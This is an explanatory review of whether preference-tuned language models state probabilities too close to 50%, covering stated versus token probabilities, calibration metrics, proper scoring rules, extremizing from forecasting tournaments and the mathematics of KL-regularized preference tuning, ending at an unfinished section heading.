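# Do preference-tuned language models understate their confidence?

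## What the claim says and how a stated probability is judged

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text, given the text so far. Developers first train it only to predict text in a very large body of writing, which produces a base model. A base model continues documents, so it may follow a question with more questions instead of an answer. Developers train it further to make it a better assistant. All of this later training is called post-training, and one part of it, preference tuning, rewards the model for answers that people prefer.

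In preference tuning, people usually pick the better of two answers to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their picks by scoring each answer. The language model is then trained to write answers that score well. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the reward model learns only from the difference between two scores, its scores rank answers but have no absolute meaning, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out. A score of 3 does not mean that an answer is 95% likely to be correct. Comparing two answers also does not test whether events that a model calls 70% likely happen 70% of the time.

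Some forecasters think this training makes language models hedge, meaning that they state probabilities closer to 50% than their evidence supports. In *AIA Forecaster*, a paper on a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, Alur, Stadie and colleagues (2025) write that language models hedge probably because of RLHF. As a result, they write, an event with a true probability of 85% may get a forecast of 60%.

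Their examples are two stretches of reasoning by o3, an OpenAI model. The first question was whether an index of US corporate bonds would gain over the coming month. o3 noted that such months had been positive about 61% of the time, started at 62%, listed some risks and settled on 60%. The index rose. This is weak evidence of hedging, because an honest forecaster would give about 60% to something with a 61% historical rate, whether or not it then happened. The second question was whether César Cielo's world record in the 50-meter freestyle would stand for another month. o3 calculated from the record's 14-year life that it had a better than 99% chance of surviving any given week, then cut its estimate from 98% to 97%, explicitly to hedge against unknowns. But 97% may have been quite reasonable, because the month included the Paris Olympics, when swimmers are at their fastest.

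Single cases like these cannot settle much. Still, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) cites the claim as a known tendency, although its attempted remedy, moving forecasts further from 50%, made them slightly less accurate. Testing the claim properly requires first deciding which number to test, then gathering many forecasts with known outcomes and choosing a way to score them.

### One question asked two ways

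A tuned model asked for the capital of Australia and the probability that its answer is right might write "Canberra" and "0.95". The 0.95 is a stated probability, which the model generates as text in the same way as "Canberra". The answer probability is the chance that the model's output distribution gave to "Canberra" as the reply. Anyone with access to the distribution can calculate it from the probabilities of the tokens, the word fragments in which the model writes. Others can estimate it by asking the question a hundred times and counting how often the model answers "Canberra". A yes-or-no question about the future also has both kinds of probability. The model can write "70%", or an experimenter can measure the probability of the word "Yes".

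In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) tested five open tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters on four sets of quiz questions. Their prompt asked for "your best guess and the probability that it is correct". They then held the answer fixed and measured its token probability after different pieces of preceding text. After the bare question, the answer's probability averaged 0.149 and fell below the models' accuracy in 18 of 20 combinations of model and dataset, which looks like underconfidence. After the prompt that asked for a guess and a probability, it averaged 0.732 and exceeded accuracy in all 20.

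So the probability a model gives an answer depends on the prompt. The figure is probably low because a chat model given only a question tends to reply in a full sentence, which leaves little probability for a reply that opens with the answer. Kim and Kang's further tests fit this explanation, since most of the change came from the instruction in the prompt and little from the position of the answer.

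The stated probability is not a simple readout of the answer probability either. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports a regression of stated confidence on six summaries of the answer's token probabilities, including the mean, the lowest and the highest, for Gemma 3, an open model from Google. Together, the six explained about 10% of the variance in stated confidence. *ConfTuner* (2025) also explains that after the word "Confidence:", the model assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100, and the number it writes is one selection from these. A model that writes 80 may have given 90 nearly as much probability.

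In *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026) repeat the common finding that post-training makes models less calibrated on multiple-choice tests. They also warn that a model can have good token probabilities and bad stated ones, or the reverse. A result about one kind of probability therefore does not carry over to the other.

### Compression, substitution and clustering

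"Tuned models understate their confidence" can mean at least three things, and each would leave different traces in the data.

Under compression, a model states probabilities closer to 50% than its evidence supports. For example, it states 70% when the evidence supports 90%, and 30% when the evidence supports 10%. Events that the evidence makes more likely still get higher probabilities. Compression is therefore a fairly benign fault, because anyone who knows how strong it is can correct for it with arithmetic. Its sign is that events given 70% happen more than 70% of the time, while events given 30% happen less than 30% of the time.

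Under substitution, the model gives the average opinion in its sources instead of its own reading of the evidence. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) gives an example about people that also applies to models. Several forecasters, each using different evidence, all say 90%. Someone who had all of that evidence should go above 90%, but the average of the forecasts is still 90%. A model that read everything these forecasters wrote and then reported 90% would be repeating their opinions without combining their evidence. Substitution doesn't always push forecasts toward 50%, because a model that averages overconfident commentators will be overconfident too. The signs of substitution would be that a model's forecasts track published opinion or a market price more closely than the outcomes justify, and that combining them with that price adds no accuracy.

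Substitution is the hardest of these ideas to define, because the consensus is often the best available evidence. A forecaster who repeats a well-informed market price has done nothing wrong. A model can be faulted for substitution only where it had evidence that the consensus did not fully reflect.

Clustering means that the model gives the same few probabilities whatever the question. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which stated confidence was almost always near the maximum, whether or not the answer was correct. Kim and Kang placed ready-made answers in the model's reply and let it write only the probability. The probabilities it gave for correct answers barely differed from those it gave for plausible wrong ones. Clustering near the top of the scale produces overconfidence, but clustering around 60% would look like hedging. In a histogram of forecasts,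 clustering appears as spikes, because questions with unequal evidence get the same number. No formula applied to that number alone can fix this, because two questions that both received 70% will get the same corrected value.

A model can have all of these faults at once, and one fault can look like another. For example, a model that gives 65% for anything between fairly likely and nearly certain will look compressed in most statistics, but correcting for compression will only partly fix its probabilities.

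### What an honest number costs

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. Of the events that a well-calibrated forecaster puts at 70%, about 70% happen. Calibration is a property of a whole set of forecasts, and a calibrated set can still be useless. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense give the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its stated confidence does not help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. It lacks resolution, the degree to which forecasts separate events that happen from events that do not.

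The Brier score, the standard score for forecasts of yes-or-no events, reflects both qualities. It is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier, who proposed the score in 1950, with first addressing the problem of designing a score that forecasters could not improve by being dishonest. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule, and forecasters get their best expected score under it by reporting the probability they actually hold. The Brier score is strictly proper, which means that any other report gives a worse expected score.

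The proof takes one line. Let p be the probability that the evidence warrants and q the probability that the forecaster states. The event happens with probability p and the penalty is then (1 − q)². Otherwise the penalty is q². The expected penalty is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = q² − 2pq + p = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The term p(1 − p) comes from uncertainty about the outcome and does not depend on q. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q equals p.

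When the evidence warrants 90%, a forecaster who states 90% expects to lose 0.09 per question. Stating 70% raises the expected loss to 0.13, stating 99% raises it to 0.098, and stating 50% raises it to 0.25. Understating 90% as 70% therefore adds about five times as much loss as overstating it as 99%.

That ratio is specific to the Brier score. Another strictly proper rule, the logarithmic score, sets the penalty as the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. On the same questions, the average penalty is 0.325 for saying 90%, 0.441 for saying 70% and 0.470 for saying 99%. The overconfident forecaster now does worse than the hedger, because the penalty is very large the one time in ten that the event doesn't happen. Waghmare and Ziegel make the general point that the honest forecast is best under any proper rule, but different proper rules rank imperfect forecasters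 differently, even with unlimited data. A study that uses the Brier score will tend to give a model only a small penalty for saying 99% when it should have said 90%.

### Extremizing and the calibration slope

If a model compresses its forecasts, the obvious remedy is to push them back outward. The usual method works on odds. A probability of 90% means odds of 9 to 1, and the natural logarithm of 9 is about 2.2. At 50% the log odds are 0, and at 10% they are −2.2, so the scale is symmetrical around an even chance. Multiply the log odds by a factor a, convert back to a probability, and the result is

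p^a / (p^a + (1 − p)^a).

Han and Budescu (2022), in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, trace the formula to a 1978 paper by Karmarkar and note that it leaves 0%, 50% and 100% unchanged. When *a* is above 1, the formula moves every other probability toward 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, which forecasters call extremizing. For example, *a* = 2 changes 70% to 84%. When *a* is below 1, the formula moves probabilities toward 50%, so *a* = ½ changes 99% to about 91%.

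Extremizing is equivalent to Platt scaling, a machine learning method, with no shift term, as Alur and colleagues show. Platt scaling multiplies the log odds by a, adds a shift b, and passes the sum through the logistic function, which turns log odds back into probabilities. Dividing the top and bottom of the formula above by p^a gives 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^a), which is the logistic function of a times the log odds.

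Without the shift, the formula treats 50% as the point of complete ignorance, which is wrong for many questions. Satopää and Ungar imagine a region where it rains on 20% of days and forecasts for tomorrow average 30%. The forecasters have evidence for rain, so a bolder forecast would be above 30%. The formula with a = 2 gives 16%, which is below even the base rate. Satopää and Ungar define extremizing as moving away from the base rate, which is the same as moving away from 50% only when half of all events happen. On a set of questions where most events don't happen, the plain formula can push some forecasts the wrong way.

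The same idea can be used for measurement by finding the value of a that best fits the outcomes, instead of choosing it. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* credits this procedure to the statistician David Cox in 1958. The procedure regresses the outcomes on the log odds of the forecasts, which gives an intercept and a slope, called the calibration slope. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019) explain in *Calibration* that the target slope for medical risk models is 1. A slope below 1 means the forecasts are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are too moderate.

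Suppose the right probability is 90% for half of the questions and 10% for the other half, which gives log odds of ±2.2. A forecaster who says 70% and 30% instead has log odds of ±0.85, so the slope is 2.2 / 0.85, or about 2.6. A forecaster who says 99% and 1% has log odds of ±4.6 and a slope of about 0.48. A forecaster who always says 50% has log odds of zero, which stay at zero whatever they are multiplied by.

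Real slopes are usually less extreme. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for predicting obstructed coronary arteries that was built on patients from 18 European and American centers. It had a slope of 0.63 when researchers tested it on 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. They also warn that forecasts with a slope near 1 can still be poorly calibrated, because they may be too extreme in one part of the scale and too cautious in another. To draw the full curve, they suggest using at least 200 events that happened and 200 that did not. Forecasting tests often have far fewer. Alur and colleagues mention one contest, run by the forecasting site Metaculus, with just 48 questions for comparing models with people.

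A slope above 1 does not by itself show that preference tuning causes underconfidence, either. Satopää and Ungar prove that averages of different calibrated forecasts are too close to the base rate, so a system that averages ten runs of a model can have a slope above 1 even if no single run is underconfident.

### What calibration error leaves out

Much of the research on language models reports the expected calibration error (ECE) rather than the slope or the Brier score. To compute it, one sorts predictions into bins by confidence, then averages the absolute gap between mean confidence and accuracy across the bins, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. Because the gaps are absolute, ECE doesn't show whether a model overstates or understates its confidence.

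The set of questions from the last example, half warranting 90% and half 10%, shows how much else disappears:

| What the forecaster states | Expected Brier score | ECE | Calibration slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 10% | 0.09 | 0 | 1 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.13 | 0.20 | about 2.6 |
| 99% and 1% | 0.098 | 0.09 | about 0.48 |
| Always 50% | 0.25 | 0 | undefined |

The forecaster who always says 50% has the same perfect ECE as the honest forecaster, because half of all the events happen. On any set of questions, stating the overall rate every time brings ECE to zero. Satopää and Ungar remark that no forecast is more underconfident than the base rate, yet it is perfectly calibrated. A model that hedged completely, by always stating the base rate, would therefore pass a calibration test perfectly. Only a measure that registers resolution, such as the Brier score, would detect the hedging.

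A high ECE is just as ambiguous, since both the hedger at 70% and the overconfident forecaster at 99% have one. In language models, a high ECE often reflects overconfidence. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports average stated confidence 60 to 78 percentage points above accuracy. One model, Gemma-3-4B, answered about 16% of questions correctly and had an ECE of 0.78 for its stated confidence, which implies that it typically claimed to be about 94% sure.

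Whether a model looks overconfident or underconfident also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that attaches "50%" to every answer looks badly overconfident on a quiz where it gets 16% right and badly underconfident on one where it gets 90% right. In quiz studies the stated probability is that the model's own answer is correct, while in forecasting studies it is that an event will happen, so a shift toward 50% can be called overconfidence in one literature and underconfidence in the other.

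Developers could clear up some of this by publishing calibration figures for their own models. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked the technical reports and model cards of nine recent releases, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found dozens of benchmarks but no calibration results.

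## Evidence from forecasting tournaments: why averaged forecasts sit too close to 50%

Much of the evidence for extremizing comes from a contest between human forecasters. In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, had five university research groups compete to forecast world events. Each group recruited its own forecasters, chose how to question them and combined their answers into one probability per question. The winning group, the Good Judgment Project, extremized its averages, moving them away from 50%. A language model learns from many people's writing, so its forecasts might have the same fault as those averages. Whether they do depends on why the averages were too close to 50%.

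### The Good Judgment Project

Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe the project's first two years. The first year began with 2,246 people, all with at least a bachelor's degree, recruited through professional societies, alumni associations, science blogs and word of mouth. Over the two years, participants forecast 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average, and forecasters could revise their probabilities at any time. The project paid them $150 or $250 a year regardless of accuracy, but leader boards showed the best Brier scores. It added up the squared errors for both "yes" and "no", so a constant 50% forecast scores 0.5 instead of the 0.25 it would score on "yes" alone.

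The project also randomly assigned some forecasters to work alone and others to work in teams, and gave some of them 45 minutes of training in probability. After the first year, it put the top 2% into five teams of 12 and called them superforecasters. On second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month, the superforecasters' forecasts from the final week scored 0.07, compared with 0.26 for untrained people working alone.

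IARPA judged the groups by the Brier scores of their combined forecasts. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, report that the project's best algorithms were on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts and beat the simple average of a control group by 60%. They attribute gains of roughly 10% each to better recruits, training, and teams or markets, and another 35% gain over unweighted averaging to an algorithm that extremized log odds. Extremizing probably accounts for only part of that 35%, because the best algorithm, as Mellers and colleagues describe it, also gave some forecasters more weight than others and discounted old forecasts.

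The individual forecasters were slightly overconfident. When Mellers and colleagues plotted how often each person's favored outcome happened, every point fell below the line of perfect calibration. The worst errors were in forecasts of 100%, which were right only about 70% of the time when made in the first fifth of a question's life. Even so, the project could improve the average of the individual forecasts by making it more confident.

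### Random error and missing evidence

Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, give random error as one reason averaged forecasts sit too close to 50%. The probability scale stops at 0% and 100%, so a forecaster who should say 99% has much more room to err downward than upward. Suppose the evidence warrants 95% and three people judge it with errors that are symmetrical in log odds, giving forecasts of 81%, 95% and 99%. Their mean is about 92%, because the lowest forecast is 14 points too low while the highest is only 4 points too high.

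The median of those three forecasts is 95%, so using the median avoids the pull toward 50%. Averaging the log odds also gives 95%, because log odds have no upper or lower limit to compress the errors on one side. Baron and colleagues say only that the effect "arguably" disappears for log odds. It disappears exactly in this example because the errors are symmetrical on that scale, and real errors may not be.

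The other reason is that each forecaster allows for things they don't know. Someone who has read one good report may sensibly stop at 70% because other reports could point the other way. But if the other forecasters have read those reports, and those reports also favor the event, the group has less reason to be cautious than any of its members. No kind of average can fix this, because the mean, the median and the mean of the log odds all stay at 70% if everyone says 70%.

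Baron and colleagues point out that the median can help distinguish between the two causes, random error and differences in the forecasters' evidence. If the mean of a set of forecasts needs extremizing but the median does not, random error is the likely cause. If the median needs it too, the forecasters probably held different evidence.

Both effects appear in the project's data. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, in *Decomposing the Effects of Crowd-Wisdom Aggregators*, fitted a statistical model that splits forecasting error into bias, noise and missing information. Among untrained people working alone, 30 days before the outcome, averaging improved the Brier score by about 0.07 by reducing noise, but worsened it by about 0.02 because the average had more bias and less information than the individual forecasts. Averaging on the probit scale, which stretches the ends of the probability range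 much as log odds do, almost eliminated the added pull toward 50%, but the average still failed to combine what different people knew.

### What three forecasts of 70% are worth

Suppose an event has an even chance before anyone looks at the evidence. Three people look, and each says 70%. Starting from odds of 1 to 1, each person's evidence has moved the odds to 7 to 3, so it is 7/3 times as likely to turn up if the event is going to happen as if it is not. If the three pieces of evidence are independent once the outcome is fixed, Bayes' rule multiplies them:

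(7/3) × (7/3) × (7/3) = 343/27, or about 12.7 to 1.

If three people start at 50% and each move to 70% on independent evidence, their combined odds are (7/3)³, which gives a probability of about 93%. Extremizing their average forecast by a factor of 3 gives the same result. If all three read the same report, there is only one piece of evidence and the right answer is 70%. If two read the same report and the third read a different one, the odds are (7/3)², which gives about 84%.

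All three cases produce the same forecasts, so nobody can choose between 70%, 84% and 93% from the forecasts alone. *Modeling Probability Forecasts via Information Diversity* (Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar, 2014) illustrates this with coins. Someone draws a coin from a basket holding one fair coin and one two-headed coin, flips it, and gets heads. An observer should give a 2/3 chance that it is the two-headed coin. If two observers saw the same flip, their combined forecast should still be 2/3. If they saw separate flips of that coin and both landed heads, it should be 4/5.

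The correct combined forecast also depends on the base rate, as in the rain example from Satopää and Ungar. If three people with independent evidence each give a 30% chance to an event with a base rate of 20%, each person's evidence multiplies the odds by 12/7. Combining all three gives a probability of about 56%.

*Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues, 2017) explains intuitively why pooling has this effect. Every forecaster starts from the base rate, so every forecast includes it. Averaging the forecasts gives the base rate the same weight it has in each one, although the combined evidence should have reduced that weight. Extremizing removes the excess weight.

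### Averages of calibrated forecasts

Averages lose calibration even under much weaker assumptions than independent evidence. Ranjan and Gneiting (2010) proved that averages of different calibrated probabilities are too close to the base rate, except in trivial cases such as putting all the weight on one forecaster. Satopää and Ungar later extended this result to forecasts of quantities. *Combining Predictive Distributions* (2011) notes that Hora proved in 2004 that a mixture of two calibrated forecasts of a continuous quantity is also uncalibrated.

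Averaging perfectly calibrated forecasts can produce a forecast that is too close to 50%. Suppose two forecasters each get a separate clue about an event with an even chance of happening, and each clue points the right way 70% of the time. Each forecaster says 70% or 30%, depending on the clue, and is perfectly calibrated. When they disagree, the average is 50%, which is right. When both say 70%, the average is also 70%, but the event happens about 84% of the time. When both say 30%, it happens about 16% of the time.

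The general argument needs only variances. Call the weighted average of the individual forecasts' variances V. For a calibrated forecaster, the covariance between forecast and outcome equals the variance of the forecast. The covariance between the averaged forecast and the outcome is therefore V. But the variance of the averaged forecast is smaller than V, because disagreements partly cancel. With two equally weighted forecasters it is V − D, where D is a quarter of the variance of the difference between them. A regression of outcomes on the average then has a slope of

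V / (V − D),

which is above 1 unless the forecasters always agree. In the example with two clues, V is 0.04 and D is 0.0168, so the slope is about 1.7. This slope is on the probability scale and not the log-odds scale of the calibration slope, but it has the same meaning: the average should move further from the base rate.

The formula also shows that the more the forecasts disagree, the more underconfident their average is. People who combine forecasts often look for diverse ones, which helps when they want a single best estimate of a quantity. But *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of fifty years of research on the subject, warns that diversity may harm a combined probability, which becomes less sharp as the individual forecasts spread apart.

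The theorem assumes calibrated individuals, but the project's volunteers were slightly overconfident. Overconfidence counteracts averaging's pull toward 50%, so an averaged forecast should need less extremizing, but it usually still needs some.

### Is disagreement noise or information?

The mathematics depends on why forecasters differ, and researchers disagree about that. Older models treat each forecast as a measurement of one true probability, with random error. If so, forecasters differ only because they make mistakes, and averaging their forecasts on a suitable scale is about the best way to combine them. Satopää, Pemantle and Ungar find this implausible because it means that everyone is trying to apply the same procedure to the same data and making many small mistakes.

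In their alternative, the outcome depends on a large pool of tiny pieces of information, some counting for the event and some against, and the event happens if the total is positive. Each forecaster sees the sum of only part of the pool and gives the correct probability for what they saw. Two forecasters can differ because they read different articles, or because one of them used only the economic figures in an article they both read. The right amount of extremizing then depends on how much their parts overlap. The average needs almost none if the forecasters saw nearly the same part, and a great deal if each saw a small, separate part.

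Nobody can observe the overlap directly, so researchers have mostly estimated the factor from past questions. In *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014) used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical events. They averaged the log odds and multiplied the result by one fitted number, which beat several widely used ways of combining forecasts. According to *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* (Sevilla, 2021), the factors Satopää and colleagues found ranged from about 1.16 to 3.92. A factor of 1.16 changes an average forecast of 70% to 73%, and a factor of 3.92 changes it to about 97%.

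Neyman and Roughgarden (2021), in *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?*, looked for a factor that needs no past data. They imagine an opponent who knows how the forecasts will be combined and chooses what each forecaster knows to make the result as bad as possible. Without limits on the opponent, no method has guaranteed performance. For example, two people might each see one of two random coin flips when the question is whether the flips differ. Together they know the answer, but each alone can only say 50%. Neyman and Roughgarden therefore require that each extra person's information adds less the more one already knows, a condition they define precisely and call projective substitutes.

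Under this condition, they compare methods by the share of the possible improvement over the base rate that each one guarantees. The maximum is the improvement someone with all the evidence would achieve. With five forecasters, picking one at random guarantees 20%, averaging guarantees about 34%, and averaging and then moving the result away from the base rate by their chosen factor guarantees about 41%. As the number of forecasters grows, that factor approaches the square root of 3, about 1.73.

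The square root of 3 is a compromise for cases where we don't know how much the forecasters' information overlaps. The best factor is 1 if they all have the same information and much larger if their information is independent. Neyman and Roughgarden worked with estimates of quantities such as economic growth and moved those estimates linearly away from the base rate. Sevilla applied the factor to log odds instead, which would turn an average of 70% into about 81%. Neyman told Sevilla that this use went beyond the theory and that people should ultimately estimate the factor from data.

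### When to push less, or inward

Superforecasters are the clearest case in which extremizing gained little. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues compared several ways of combining their forecasts and found only small, statistically insignificant differences. Except shortly before the outcome, a plain average did as well as methods that learned from past results. Superforecasters worked in teams and shared what they found, so most of their remaining disagreement was probably noise. In crowds that shared a lot of information, a more elaborate method that tried to extract separate information from each person did worse than averaging the forecasts on the probit scale.

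The same team found that individual forecasts, like the averages, were often too close to 50%, particularly long before the outcome. This casts doubt on the view that individuals are overconfident, and it conflicts with the calibration curves of Mellers and colleagues. The two analyses covered different selections of forecasts, and the later one used only yes-or-no questions open for at most 180 days and counted "yes" as a change from the status quo, which may explain part of the difference. If the later result is right, a factor fitted to the tournament's averages corrects for both individuals' caution and the loss from pooling their forecasts.

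Sometimes the average should even move toward 50%. Consider an example from Lichtendahl and colleagues, adapted here to loans. Two analysts must forecast whether the next borrower will default. They begin by treating every default rate as equally likely, so an analyst who has seen d defaults in n loans gives a probability of (d + 1)/(n + 2). Each has seen two loans. The first analyst saw both default and forecasts 75%, while the second saw one default and forecasts 50%. The average is 62.5%.

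If the analysts saw four different loans, three of the four defaulted, so the right forecast is 4/6, or 67%, and the average should move away from 50%. But suppose one loan was in both files. It must have defaulted, because the first analyst saw only defaults. Then there are only three loans, two of which defaulted, and the right forecast is 3/5, or 60%. The average should move toward 50% because it counted the shared default twice.

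Lichtendahl and colleagues also give a formula for how fast the case for extremizing fades. For k similar forecasters, let ρ be the correlation between the information they hold. On a suitably transformed scale, the weights on their forecasts should add up to

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

The weights in an ordinary average add up to 1. With ten forecasters and a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives a total weight of about 3.6. With a correlation of 0.9, it gives about 1.1, so the ordinary average is nearly right.

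### Objections to the factor and the scoring

Sevilla objected that researchers who choose the best factor after seeing the outcomes may be fitting chance features of their questions. Satopää, Baron and colleagues say their method is robust to this because it has only one number to fit. A better answer comes from the later study of the project's data, in which Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues set aside each question in turn, fitted the correction on the others and applied it to the one set aside. The correction still improved accuracy, although for distant events it sometimes added noise, which they suspect came from overfitting.

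Sevilla's own test also addresses this concern, because it used Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, which does not depend on the outcomes. The test covered 899 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus. All the methods below gave recent forecasts more weight, and lower scores are better.

| Method | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of log odds | 0.116 | 0.370 |
| Same, extremized by 1.55, the best factor in hindsight | 0.111 | 0.350 |
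| Same, with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 50% | 0.111 | 0.351 |
| Same, with Neyman and Roughgarden's factor, away from 36% | 0.106 | 0.340 |

The theoretical factor did as well as the one Sevilla had fitted to the answers. Moving forecasts away from 36%, the share of these questions that resolved "yes", did better still. Forecasters could not have known that share exactly in advance, but Sevilla found it fairly stable over time. The gains are modest compared with the tournament's 35%, as one would expect if that figure includes more than extremizing.

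Other critics object to the scoring. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, prove that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, is not proper. That problem does not apply to the IARPA tournament, which used a proper rule. But they also show that forecasters who want a low average Brier score have a reason to avoid uncertain questions. On the usual scale from 0 to 1, a forecaster who averages 0.09 should skip every question with a probability between 10% and 90%, even if they know that probability exactly. This second problem is relevant to the tournament because its forecasters chose which questions to answer.

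Mellers and colleagues dealt with the problem by standardizing scores within each question. They also found that the benefits of training, teams and superforecaster groups held up under the logarithmic score and another proper scoring rule. These checks did not cover the extremizing algorithm. The Metaculus test is more useful for judging it, because extremizing improved both scores there.

Sempere and Lawsen describe another incentive, which is to copy the crowd's forecast rather than leave a question blank when a site scores people relative to the crowd. Copied forecasts add no evidence, so the average of a crowd that contains many of them should be extremized less than the crowd's size and unanimity suggest.

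Tetlock and colleagues report that one of the rival research teams proposed replacing the Brier score with the area under the curve, which is the chance that an event that happened got a higher forecast than one that didn't. Extremizing every average by the same factor leaves their order unchanged, so it doesn't improve this score. The measure is reasonable for someone who only needs a ranking, but it is no use for judging hedging, because a forecaster who gave 51% to everything that happened and 49% to everything that didn't would get a perfect score.

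### From a crowd to one model

Extremizing corrects a pool of forecasts, but it would make a single calibrated forecaster less accurate. If events that a model puts at 70% happen 70% of the time, changing those forecasts to 84% makes them overconfident. The success of extremizing in the tournament is therefore not evidence that a single model is underconfident.

Forecasting systems often run one model several times and average the results. If every run uses the same model and the same articles, the runs share their information and differ because the model selects its words partly at random. The random-error reason therefore applies, and the mean of the runs will be pulled toward 50% when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Using the median or the mean of the log odds should remove most of that effect. The missing-evidence reason does not apply, because the runs have no separate evidence to combine.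 If ten runs all give 70%, treating them as independent evidence would produce odds of about 4,800 to 1, even though all ten rest on the same articles.

Runs that search the web separately are an intermediate case, since they may find different articles. Models from different companies might also have some separate information. Lichtendahl and colleagues caution that models often pick up similar features from their training data, so even a varied set of models may rely on the same information.

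Missing evidence could explain why a model's single forecast sits too close to 50% only if that forecast is itself an average of opinions, which is the substitution described earlier. The forecast would have to come from commentators' conclusions rather than the evidence they cite. The commentators must also have had different evidence, and many rely on the same few polls or news reports.

Even then, the averaged forecast might not be underconfident. An earlier study by Tetlock, which the tournament paper summarizes, collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and found overconfidence among them. Such overconfidence could offset or outweigh the confidence lost through averaging.

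None of these mechanisms involves preference tuning. A base model that had learned to repeat average opinion would have the same fault before tuning, so even if extremizing improved a tuned model's forecasts, that would not show that tuning caused the problem. Fitting the extremizing factor separately to single runs, their mean and their median would help locate the cause. A factor above 1 for the mean alone would point to random error between runs. If single runs also needed a factor above 1, the cause would have to lie in how the model arrives at each number, and only a comparison with its base model could show whether tuning was responsible.

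## Theory: what preference training does to answers and to stated numbers

Preference tuning changes how often a model writes each possible reply. The same mathematics applies to answers such as "Canberra" and stated probabilities such as "70%", because both are replies. The mathematics implies that a tuned model will usually write a narrower range of both than it did before tuning. Whether the stated probabilities move closer to 50% depends on the reward model, and therefore on the preferences of the people whose choices trained it.

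### The objective and its solution

If developers trained a model to maximize reward and nothing else, its best strategy would be to write the highest-scoring reply every time. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and point out that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. To prevent it, developers subtract a penalty for moving away from the base model:

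expected reward − β × KL(π, π₀).

Here π₀ is the base model and π is the model in training. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far π has moved from π₀. It is the average of log(π(y)/π₀(y)) over replies y written by π, and it is zero if the two models are identical. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. In practice, developers usually measure the divergence from a model that has already had some instruction tuning, but the mathematics is the same.

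The model that maximizes this objective gives each reply the probability

π*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reward and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short. With some rearranging, the objective becomes β log Z − β × KL(π, π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second costs nothing only when π equals π*.

Suppose a base model answers a question with A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time. The reward model gives A a score of 1 and B a score of 0, and β is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the odds of A by exp(1/0.5), or about 7.4. The odds rise from 2.3:1 to about 17:1, so the tuned model answers A about 94.5% of the time. It scores 0.85 on the objective, compared with 0.70 for the base model and 0.82 for a model that always answers A (a reward of 1 minus a penalty of 0.18).

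For answers, then, tuning does the opposite of hedging. A model that was divided 70 to 30 becomes almost certain.

Korbak and colleagues read the formula as Bayes' rule, with the base model as the prior, the reward as the evidence and the tuned model as the posterior. The reward is evidence about which reply people would prefer, so it is evidence about the truth only if people can recognize a true answer.

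The formula can also count that evidence more than once. Reward models usually use the Bradley–Terry model, in which the odds that a rater picks A over B are exp(r(A) − r(B)). A gap of one unit means odds of about 2.7 to 1, so 73% of raters pick A. Tuning multiplies the base model's odds by the raters' odds raised to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the raters' odds are counted once. When β is 0.5, they are squared, as if a second group of raters had independently reached the same verdict. When β is 0.1, they are raised to the tenth power.

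Whether this harms calibration depends on whether the raters can recognize the right answer. Take 100 questions on which the base model gives its top answer a probability of 70% and is right 70 times. If the raters can't check answers and always pick the model's top answer, its probability rises to 94.5% but it is still right only 70 times, so the model is badly overconfident. If the raters always recognize the right answer, that answer's probability rises to 94.5% on the 70 questions where it was already the top answer, and from 30% to 76% on the other 30. The model's top answer is then right on all 100 questions but has an average probability of 89%, so the model is slightly underconfident. Multiple-choice studies mostly find overconfidence after tuning, as in the first case.

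### Why the replies narrow

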